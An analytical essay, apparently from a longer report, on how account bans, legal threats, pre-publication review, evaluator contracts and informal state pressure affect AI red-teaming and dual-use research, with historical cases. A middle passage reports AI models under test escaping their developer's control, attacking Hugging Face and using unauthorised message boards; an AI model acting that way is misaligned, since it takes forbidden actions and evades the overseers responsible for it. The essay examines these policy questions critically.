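In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of how companies' power to ban accounts and threaten legal action affects research. They compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into another user's account, and left out jailbreaks. Anthropic and Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This made their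 promises less reassuring, because a company embarrassed by a researcher's findings could decide that the researcher wasn't protected.

A suspended researcher might not find out why. Longpre and colleagues found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and they found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They found neither at Anthropic, Meta or Cohere.

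### Suspensions and the fear of them

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They describe only one case, in which the artist Reid Southen and Gary Marcus found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

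Southen is a co-author of the paper, so the account is first-hand but comes from a party to the dispute. It also concerns copyright rather than misuse, and companies have a particular reason to dislike evidence that their products copy protected images, because the owners can sue. The anonymous cases may be closer to jailbreak research, but readers can't tell how many there were, what tests led to them, or whether the companies later restored the accounts. Some bans may have been automatic responses to dangerous requests, and nobody at the company may have known that the user was a researcher.

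The evidence of fear is weaker than the evidence of suspensions because it comes from informal discussions among the authors and colleagues who do this work. They described researchers who shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, or who studied milder attacks because they didn't know how companies would react to more dangerous ones. Others, they said, waited to see what happened to the first people who tried a kind of test, then copied whatever had gone unpunished.

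Longpre and colleagues call this an "imperfect sample" because they spoke only to people who had chosen to do safety research. It would therefore leave out the people most deterred, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. On the other hand, the authors were campaigning for a remedy, and their colleagues may have shared their view of the problem. The authors don't estimate how many projects researchers abandoned, though for social media they cite a 2023 Ars Technica report that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue.

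Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, told policymakers that AI companies discourage safety research by "implicitly threatening" to ban people who demonstrate flaws. That claim is stronger than the evidence in the earlier paper, in which they and their co-authors wrote that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The earlier paper also lists well over a dozen published studies of jailbreaks and related attacks, so the terms didn't stop this kind of research.

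Account bans and legal threats may have changed which models red-teaming researchers studied. According to Longpre and colleagues, most of this research was on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. Llama was popular because researchers could download and test it on their own computers without risking an account. Researchers who choose it for that reason learn less about the safeguards that protect hosted models. But some may choose Llama because they need to examine its internal workings, so its popularity isn't a reliable measure of how much researchers fear bans or legal action.

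Lax enforcement can still deter people who don't know it is lax. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher would lose 26 weeks of work on other projects if her account were banned, and that the chance of a ban is 2%. If she knows this, her expected loss is about half a week, and she will probably go ahead. If she doesn't know and guesses 30%, her expected loss is nearly eight weeks, and she may well choose another subject.

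Companies could help researchers estimate their risk of a ban by publishing how often they suspend researchers. According to the website No AI Lockout, Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in one reporting period and granting 1,700 of 52,000 appeals. If these second-hand figures are right, about 3% of appeals succeeded. But the figures don't separate researchers from spammers and criminals, so researchers can't use them to estimate their own risk.

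### Could a developer sue?

In the United States, two laws cause most of the worry. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or beyond what she is allowed. Longpre and colleagues think developers could use it against people who access a model in unintended ways, though they acknowledge that applying it to attacks on AI is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) generally makes it unlawful to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, according to the U.S. Copyright Office.

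Longpre and colleagues describe no case in which an AI developer sued a safety researcher. The closest example is from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. When OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large, well-funded opponent, which is very different from suing a graduate student, but a graduate student might still notice that the company was willing to describe probing a model as hacking.

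Prosecution is a smaller concern than it used to be. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the computer-misuse law for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A study of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, may not count as security research. The policy also doesn't prevent companies from suing.

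Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 of the DMCA. Researchers seeking clearer protection asked for one covering research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, but the Librarian refused it in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, had recommended the refusal. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she accepted that trustworthy AI was important, but thought the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than from section 1201. An exemption therefore "would not ameliorate their concerns", according to the final rule, which Levy quotes for Bloomberg Law.

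The NTIA, the federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult, had supported the research exemption. An official at the Office said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the refusal was not a judgement on it, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law called the reasoning for refusing the exemption "good news", because the Copyright Office had clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. A red-teamer who uses only those techniques has less need for an exemption.

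During the same proceeding, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) argued that the large number of signatures on a letter asking for protection showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The signatures are good evidence that people wanted protection, but they don't show how many had dropped a project for lack of it.

If Perlmutter was right, the risk of losing account access matters more than copyright law. Even with a copyright exemption, a researcher could lose access to her account the day after publishing.

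### How a threat stopped a paper in 2001

A company can stop a paper without going to court, as the recording industry once did. In 2000 a music industry group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), invited the public to try to defeat technologies for protecting recordings. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, succeeded and wrote a paper about it. An academic workshop accepted the paper in February 2001 after its reviewers ranked it highly, according to a declaration posted by EFF (2001).

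On 9 April Oppenheim (2001), an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America and SDMI's secretary, sent Felten the *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*. He argued that the challenge's rules allowed participants to attack the samples but not to publish what they had learned, and that publication could lead to action under the DMCA. He asked Felten to withdraw the paper and make sure the workshop's copies were destroyed. He also sent the letter to the workshop's programme chair, who worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, the chair's commanding officer, Princeton's general counsel and the head of Felten's department.

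On 26 April, Felten announced at the workshop that his team would not present. In his statement, Felten (2001) said that a lawsuit would be expensive and uncertain "regardless of the merits of the other side's case", and that the authors didn't want to expose themselves, their employers or the organisers to one.

This is self-censorship by the test in the first section, since Felten wanted to publish and said the threat was why he didn't. He was threatened even though Oppenheim conceded in the letter that the team didn't intend to do anything illegal. The choice of recipients probably mattered as much as the legal argument, because the letter put pressure on people who would share the cost of a lawsuit but had much less reason than the authors to care about the paper.

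The story became public despite the threat. The Register ran an article headlined "SDMI cracks revealed" three days before Felten's announcement, and Felten made his reasons public. He then became a plaintiff in a court challenge to the DMCA brought with EFF's help.

Threats can even provoke publication. As a reminder of what can happen when companies overreach with legal threats or break good-faith commitments, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

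The Felten case is unusually well documented because the industry put its threat in writing and Felten explained his decision in public. It shows that private pressure can stop a presentation without a lawsuit, but not how often this happens in AI.

### What would a safe harbour promise?

Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would promise not to sue people who research in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The proposal would therefore protect researchers who wait until that period ends to publish, but not those who release a working jailbreak immediately.

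On 20 January, HackerOne launched a ready-made version that companies can adopt for their AI systems. It covers much of the legal half of the proposal (HackerOne, 2026).

| | Legal safe harbour (Longpre and colleagues) | Technical safe harbour (Longpre and colleagues) | HackerOne's AI safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by the developer | Promises not to sue | Not covered | Promises not to sue |
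| Terms that forbid the test | Waived for the research | Research may go against the company's interests | Limited exemptions |
| Account bans | Not covered | Reasonable efforts to avoid them, with appeals and reinstatement | No explicit promise |
| Legal action by others | Developer makes known that the research was in good faith | Not covered | Developer supports the researcher |
| Who judges good faith | Not the developer alone | A transparent appeals process, ideally with independent review | Both sides, using accepted standards if they disagree |

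Longpre and colleagues propose legal protection for red-teamers that depends on what people do, so criminals couldn't get it just by claiming to be researchers. The developer could still sue someone who broke the rules by using a jailbreak to commit fraud or by publishing it before the agreed date. A company also can't waive criminal law. Deliberately generating some kinds of images is illegal in certain places even for a red-teamer, and only governments can change that.

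This reply works well for lawsuits, because a court can look at the person's conduct afterwards. It works less well for account bans, because a developer has to decide at once whether to cut off someone who asks for help with a weapon, and a careful tester's requests may look just like a terrorist's. If the developer waits for proof of bad faith, the terrorist may already have the answer, and a later lawsuit can't undo that.

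Anthropic recently cut off scientists who had hidden their location and obscured the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The company didn't know whether they were trying to make a dangerous pathogen, and acted on the concealment. Longpre and colleagues recommend judging conduct in this way, and the decision seems reasonable. But a red-teamer may also have to disguise her purpose, because a model that detects a test may respond differently than it would to a criminal. A sensible rule would let her hide her purpose from the model as long as she had told the company who she was.

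Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways of protecting researchers from account suspensions. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance and give them access that the developer could trace to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. Or the developer could suspend suspicious accounts as it does now, but give researchers a transparent appeal, with a reply within a fixed time and reasons for the decision. Advance approval prevents interruptions, but it favours researchers with institutional backing, and the developer could leave its harshest critics off the list of partners. An appeal is open to anyone but may be decided too late for a paper with a deadline. A developer could offer both, with advance approval for tests that involve the most dangerous subjects.

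*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), the follow-up paper, has 34 authors from organisations that include Google and Microsoft. It offers legal wording that developers can adopt. In Stanford CRFM's summary of the proposal, a developer should commit not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher broke its rules of engagement. Under the policies that Anthropic and Meta had in 2024, the company could decide that a researcher had acted in bad faith without pointing to anything the researcher had done.

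### What companies have changed

The clearest change came from OpenAI, which extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the first paper. Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this protected.

HackerOne's AI safe harbour framework could spread such protection more widely, but adopters are hard to find. HackerOne's launch announcement lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the framework. CyberScoop names no adopters either, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to its request for comment. Companies that adopt the framework get a badge on their HackerOne page, so researchers can check before they start.

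According to HackerOne's guidance, new bounty programmes get its older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, unless they opt out, but they have to opt in to the safe harbour for AI research. A company that opts in can't later withdraw protection from work that qualified for it, which helps researchers who may publish months after testing.

Adopting the safe harbour also wouldn't extend a company's programme to more systems, and the promise not to sue covers only AI that the company owns or controls. If a shop adopts the safe harbour for a customer service chatbot built on another company's model, a researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot has a promise from the shop but not from the company that made the model.

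Elsewhere, little seems to have changed between 2024 and 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that probing for harmful answers still violates developers' usage policies, and that existing safe harbours may not clearly apply because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Anthropic's new cyber programme is more favourable to researchers, but it covers only one model and one kind of harm. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers access to more permissive models, but those researchers must still follow its usage policies and terms.

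Some rules have become stricter. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that in December 2025 Reddit closed a jailbreaking forum with more than 229,000 members while X was changing its terms to make jailbreaking punishable. The forum probably served both hobbyists who tested models and people who wanted to misuse them, so closing it may have prevented some harm. The closure also removed a place where outsiders could see which techniques were circulating. FAR.AI's team had built its test partly from material on hobbyist forums.

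Even a policy that welcomes outside testing can be poorly suited to AI research. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy asks people to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. One demonstration is usually enough for a flaw in a website, but a researcher measuring how often a model's safeguards fail has to get past them many times, and any testing after the first success could exceed the minimum.

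## Who reviews findings before they are published?

Researchers who aren't at risk of losing their accounts or being sued may still need someone's approval to publish. AI companies review their employees' papers before release. Developers that give outside testers special access to a model often read the testers' reports before publication. Governments sometimes see findings early too, and they can withhold the results of their own tests. Researchers can still post a paper online if a conference rejects it, but an employer, or a developer with a strict enough contract, can block publication entirely.

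### What employers change

In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its existing checks on its scientists' papers. Dave and Dastin revealed it for Reuters that December, using internal documents and interviews. According to Insurance Journal's reprint of their report, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing topics such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. VOA Learning English gives a longer list of topics, which includes the oil industry, China, Covid-19, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

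Google already checked papers for trade secrets when it added another review step. On an internal page explaining the step, it warned that seemingly inoffensive projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". This list mixes reasons to protect other people with reasons to protect Google, so an author asked to make changes under the policy might not have known which kind lay behind the request.

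In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about the recommendation systems that choose what YouTube shows people. Reuters saw a draft, and Hasnain reproduces the passage about it in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*. The draft raised concerns that the technology could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version instead said the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. A senior manager had told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. Google declined to comment to Reuters.

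The warning about polarisation could not have helped an attacker, so safety doesn't explain why it disappeared. Reuters could identify the change only because there was a draft to compare with the published paper. Google also wanted to be consulted before projects began, and if a researcher drops a project at that stage, there is no draft or paper to compare.

More recent reports about Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, come closer to red-teaming than the Google papers that Reuters described, which weren't about misuse. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had made publication harder, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade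 several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

Researchers told a newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers on other companies' vulnerabilities because they might look "hostile".

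A person close to DeepMind disputed this. They told the Financial Times that the lab doesn't block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaw.

Both accounts come from people the newspaper didn't name, and both could be true if DeepMind publishes most of its security papers but stopped one or two. Concern for OpenAI's users would justify telling OpenAI first and delaying publication until the flaw was fixed, but not blocking the paper permanently. Fear of looking hostile would remain even after the fix.

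DeepMind's six-month embargo is also long for this field. Transluce waits 60 days for most security vulnerabilities, and Longpre and colleagues proposed 90. The embargo has a commercial purpose, and the reports don't say that it covers jailbreak papers. If it did, many of those papers would describe safeguards that the developer had replaced before publication.

The reviewers may influence research most by discouraging projects that are never submitted to them. One DeepMind researcher said that not being allowed to publish is "a career killer". A colleague who hears this will probably choose an uncontroversial project over a study of a rival's safeguards. If she thinks the safeguards study matters more and drops it only because of the review, she is censoring herself.

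Companies do publish some findings that reflect badly on them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes people using Claude for cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons development between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI published a report in August 2026 on how models it was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers the main findings and what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

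These reports show that employers will approve some embarrassing publications. They are weaker evidence about what employers would block, because the company chooses the cases. Anthropic's report covers operations that Anthropic had disrupted, so each case includes a success for the company, and misuse that the company never noticed can't appear. The report's seventh area of harm is distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. Distillation mostly threatens Anthropic's own business. An Anthropic red-teamer who finds a failure with no accompanying success for the company might face a harder review, but outsiders can't check whether that happens.

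### What developers can change in an outside report

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack also shows unusually clearly the terms that outside evaluators accept. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined what the agents had done and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the models' unedited reasoning.

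OpenAI could redact information that wasn't public. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators said at the top of their post that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

That sentence helps readers a lot, because they can't tell whether a redaction hides a server's address or a damning fact. The investigators had seen the redacted material, so they could say whether it mattered. Readers still had to trust someone, but it was now METR and Redwood instead of OpenAI.

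The agreed scope probably kept more out of the report than the redactions did. Redwood Research says the agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, and that the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July.

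A narrow scope can be reasonable for a brief investigation by two small teams, but this one excluded several of the questions that would interest OpenAI's critics most. Unlike a redaction, an excluded question leaves no visible mark, so a reader wouldn't know what was missing unless the investigators said so. METR and Redwood disclosed the exclusions and added that they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

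Developers may soon negotiate many more such agreements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses terms for evaluators who get deep access to a company's systems, staff and documents. Clear access rights make it harder for a developer to cut off a review once evaluators find something worrying, though nobody can predict everything they will need to see. The paper warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence. Notes deserve more attention, because a developer that keeps them can make it hard for evaluators to defend their conclusions later, even if it can't edit the report.

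### The AEF-1 standard

An evaluator who refuses a restrictive contract may lose the work to one who accepts it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by agreeing on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum has published such terms in a standard called AEF-1, whose first version dates from December 2025. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the group as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations.

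SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm. It helped write AEF-1, a standard that covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio explains how it applies the standard: it takes no funding that depends on its results, and if it thinks it had too little access to judge a model properly, it says so in its public report.

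According to Transluce, AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during independent evaluations (Requirement 5.4). Transluce designed its own policy to be consistent with this requirement.

SecureBio, Transluce and FAR.AI give developers different powers over what they publish. FAR.AI sets out its terms in *We are committed to transparency*.

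| Evaluator | What a developer can keep out | What the evaluator promises | What the evaluator may withhold on its own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Confidential business information | Unfavourable results stay in | Dangerous biological information, judged against a reference set, by outside consultation, or both |
| FAR.AI | Confidential information, often including results from unreleased models | Freedom to comment on publicly available models | Details that would clearly harm safety, such as a flaw with no patch yet |
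| Transluce | Whatever a binding agreement covers | A good-faith attempt to keep to the spirit of its policy | Information likely to do more harm than good, and some attack examples needed for retesting |

SecureBio's terms give the developer the least opportunity to hide a bad result. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but it can't redact a finding for being unfavourable. If SecureBio removes anything, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so the developer can't quote only the flattering parts.

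SecureBio doesn't say how long a developer has to comment or who settles disputes over what counts as confidential. For example, a developer whose biological safeguards failed in 30 of 100 tests might argue that the failure rate is confidential because competitors could use it. SecureBio's rule against hiding poor performance should override that argument, but the developer could still spend weeks making it. If the report appears after the model's launch, early customers will have chosen the model without it.

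FAR.AI will delay publication to prevent a clear safety harm, but not to spare a particular company competitive harm. It has turned down contracts that restricted its rights, which it can afford to do because it caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total. A young organisation that gets most of its income from two developers might find the same policy much harder to keep.

FAR.AI also admits that it often can't comment publicly on its tests of unreleased models. This restriction is understandable before release, since the developer may still fix any problems the tests find. But if it continues after release, the public can't tell whether a model passed FAR.AI's tests, failed them, or was never tested. Developers can then advertise good results and keep bad ones confidential under contract. FAR.AI's freedom to comment on publicly available models limits this, because it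 could retest the released version and publish its findings.

Transluce's exception for binding agreements is a bigger weakness, because an evaluator could publish a generous disclosure policy and then sign a contract that overrides it. But another exception gives developers that want early warnings a reason to treat testers well. Transluce may withhold advance notice from a developer that offers no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.

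AEF-1 doesn't remove the pressure on evaluators to be invited back. Even under perfect terms, a developer may deny early access to its next model to an evaluator who published a harsh report, and it wouldn't have to put the reason in writing. An evaluator who softens a conclusion to keep her access is censoring herself, and readers can't detect this from the developer's redactions.

### What governments see and what they publish

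The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests companies' models and decides how much to say about its own findings. For example, Davies's figure of seven hours to break some models shows the public that the safeguards can fail and roughly how much work that takes, but it is of almost no use to an attacker.

In UK AISI's published summary of the Canadian institute's position, "selective disclosure" means that evaluators explain a test's purpose and methods but withhold sensitive details, including test material on weapons and what they have learned about getting past safeguards. They do this partly to prevent misuse and partly to keep test questions out of models' training data.

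Headline results mean little without context. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state what they wanted to learn and what kind of user the test represents. If a government team of specialists breaks a model in seven hours, a teenager might not be able to do it in that time, and a well-funded criminal group might need less. An institute can explain who did the work without revealing their methods.

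Outsiders can't repeat a test whose method is secret, so they have to trust the institute. This seems more reasonable than trusting a developer to grade itself, because the institute doesn't sell the model. But the institute may depend on developers for early access, and it belongs to a government that may want AI companies to invest in the country. After a discussion of evaluation practice, UK AISI reported that what evaluators should share "remains an open question". An institute can also decline to release a study, as the US standards agency NIST did with one of its red-teaming exercises.

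Governments can also ask to see what companies are about to publish. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic promised to give US government partners its threat-intelligence reporting "in advance of publication". It did not say how far in advance, or mention any power for officials to block, delay or edit a report. The promise covers Anthropic's own reports, not papers by outside researchers. The National Security Agency's past review of cryptography papers went further, since it was meant to let officials object before academics published.

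Sharing a report on a hacking group before publication is sensible because publication alerts the group that someone has noticed it, and investigators may want to preserve evidence or warn victims first. If Anthropic kept its promise, US officials read the *Threat Intelligence Report* of September 2026 before the public did.

Officials can influence a report even without formal power to block it. Anthropic made the promise in the post announcing the end of the export controls that had led it to suspend Fable 5. A company in that position would probably take it seriously if an official called a paragraph unhelpful. This is a reason to watch how the arrangement works, but it isn't evidence that any official has asked for a change.

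In the same post, Anthropic also promises to notify the appropriate government officials when it identifies a significant jailbreak. If an outside researcher reports one to Anthropic, officials may therefore hear of it before her readers do, although Anthropic gives the officials no say over her paper.

### Telling safety review from reputation management

A reviewer who asks for a transcript to be removed might be trying to protect the public from harmful instructions or the company from bad publicity. Readers can't see the reviewer's motives, but some features of the review make it harder to use safety as a pretext.

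Written criteria can help, but their content matters. Google's written guidance in 2020 listed reputation among its concerns. A good rule would list the material that a reviewer may remove, such as working prompts, dangerous answers and genuine trade secrets, and would forbid removing anything because a conclusion is unfavourable. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* suggests that companies should publish their policy for redacting risk reports and keep it narrow, covering chiefly important intellectual property that has little bearing on risk. Outsiders could then compare the redactions with the policy.

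A time limit matters because delay can have the same effect as a refusal. A reviewer worried about an unpatched jailbreak can say what she is waiting for and roughly when it should arrive, while someone protecting the company's image benefits from every extra month and has no date in mind. The limit should also cover reviewers who don't respond, so that an author who hears nothing for, say, 30 days may publish.

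An author also needs to be able to appeal to someone who doesn't report to the person who blocked the paper. DeepMind's researchers often had to convince several members of staff, which let more people block a paper, whereas an appeal should give the author another chance at approval. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's idea of an independent expert for disputed jailbreak grades would work here too, if the expert could see the confidential version.

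Disclosure is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt. A paper can state who reviewed it, what kind of material the reviewers removed, and whether the authors think the changes affect the conclusions. METR and Redwood did roughly this, whereas the public learned of Google's review from documents given to reporters. Authors who work for the reviewer may not feel free to complain in print, so their statement is less reliable than an outside evaluator's, but readers would still learn from it that a review took place.

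A company could go further and publish a yearly count of the papers its staff submit and the papers it approves, separated by whether safeguards held or failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it approves 18 of 20 papers in which safeguards held and eight of 20 in which they failed. The company might be protecting its reputation, or it might care only about safety, since papers about failures are more likely to contain working attacks. Examining the 12 blocked papers about failures would settle most of the question. If the company refused a paper even after its authors offered to remove every prompt and every dangerous answer, it had nothing left to object to except the conclusion.

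## What did informal state pressure do to dual-use research?

Officials can try to influence a paper informally by sending a letter that mentions a criminal law, asking authors to submit drafts voluntarily, or telling a funding agency that a project worries them. The researcher then has no order to appeal, and the public may never hear about the pressure.

American lawyers call informal state pressure "jawboning". Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, lists some of its forms: officials urge the press to withhold security information out of civic duty, withdraw benefits from businesses whose speech they dislike, threaten investigations, or criticise people in public. Much of this is lawful, and she thinks some of it is healthy, because powerful companies should hear what elected officials think of them. She also says that nobody can measure its scale with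 confidence, because informal pressure is much easier to hide than a law.

### Where US law draws the line

The leading case on informal state pressure is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban or seize anything, but it sent notices listing titles it found "objectionable" to Max Silverstein & Sons, the main wholesaler of certain publishers' paperbacks in the state. It thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation and usually added that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions. The police got copies of the lists, and an officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done.

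Silverstein received at least 35 notices. He stopped filling orders for the listed books, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers. He broke no law by selling them, and the state's attorney general conceded that several weren't legally obscene. Rhode Island argued that it had only given advice. The Court disagreed, observing that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", and held the scheme unconstitutional.

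The Court also let the publishers sue, although the notices had gone only to distributors. It reasoned that a distributor who loses a few titles has too little at stake to go to court. Similarly, a scientific journal loses little by dropping one paper, even though the author may lose a year's work.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to cut ties with it because of its views on guns. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the case could go ahead. According to SCOTUSblog, Vullo was free to criticise the NRA and pursue real violations of insurance law, but could not threaten enforcement against insurers to suppress the NRA's advocacy. JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024) quotes the opinion as saying that an official may argue forcefully for her views and hope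 that others follow.

Several appeals courts use a four-factor test to distinguish persuasion from coercion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* lists the factors as the official's authority and tone, any reference to consequences, and the recipient's response. No single factor is decisive.

An official who telephones a virologist and says that publishing her method would endanger people is using persuasion. If he adds that her laboratory's licence is up for renewal in June, the call looks like a threat. The call is harder to classify if he controls her grants but politely gives only the safety warning, because his authority suggests coercion while his tone and the lack of a stated threat suggest persuasion.

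Lakier thinks *Vullo* made the rule stricter than many lower courts had supposed. Some of those courts had asked whether the official intended to suppress speech, and others whether the threat was strong enough to overwhelm the person receiving it. She reads *Vullo* as barring officials from ever intentionally using threats or promises to suppress speech they couldn't lawfully ban, even if the attempt is feeble or fails. But the justices didn't expressly reject the lower-court decisions that applied weaker rules, so other courts may not agree with her. The NRA itself gained little, since the appeals court dismissed its suit in 2025, according to the references in the online encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

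The legal test is about the official's conduct, whereas self-censorship depends on why the researcher withheld the paper. A nervous researcher may drop a paper after a lawful phone call, while another may receive an unlawful threat but withhold her paper because she had already decided it was dangerous.

### Three cases

Governments played very different parts in the best-known disputes over dual-use papers.

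| | Nuclear fission, 1939–40 | Cryptography, 1977–82 | H5N1 influenza, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applied pressure? | Other physicists | A National Security Agency employee, then the agency | A US advisory board and the health department |
| What did researchers withhold? | Papers on reactors, carbon and plutonium | Not recorded; the agency had concerns about two of about 46 papers | Two papers, while officials sought to remove key methods |
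| For how long? | In at least one case, until after the war | Not recorded | More than four months after the board's advice |
| Did scientists share the aim? | Most did by mid-1940 | They were divided | They were divided |

### Physicists and the chain reaction

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could start a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based on the participants' letters and interviews.

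On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and not publish if fission released neutrons. He told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, so in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission released neutrons.

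Columbia's physicists had independently found the same thing, and Germany had just invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, and the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

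Leading British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy could work but went along. Joliot refused because his team thought a bomb was many years away, didn't believe everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke it. A news release had also wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced the French result.

Joliot's refusal ended the pact, because the Americans would have given up their priority for nothing. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Weart credits that paper with helping to start official research in Britain and Germany.

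When Szilard raised secrecy with the US government's uranium committee a year later, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld a paper arguing that a reactor would probably work, and had persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but kept the result secret when George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him to.

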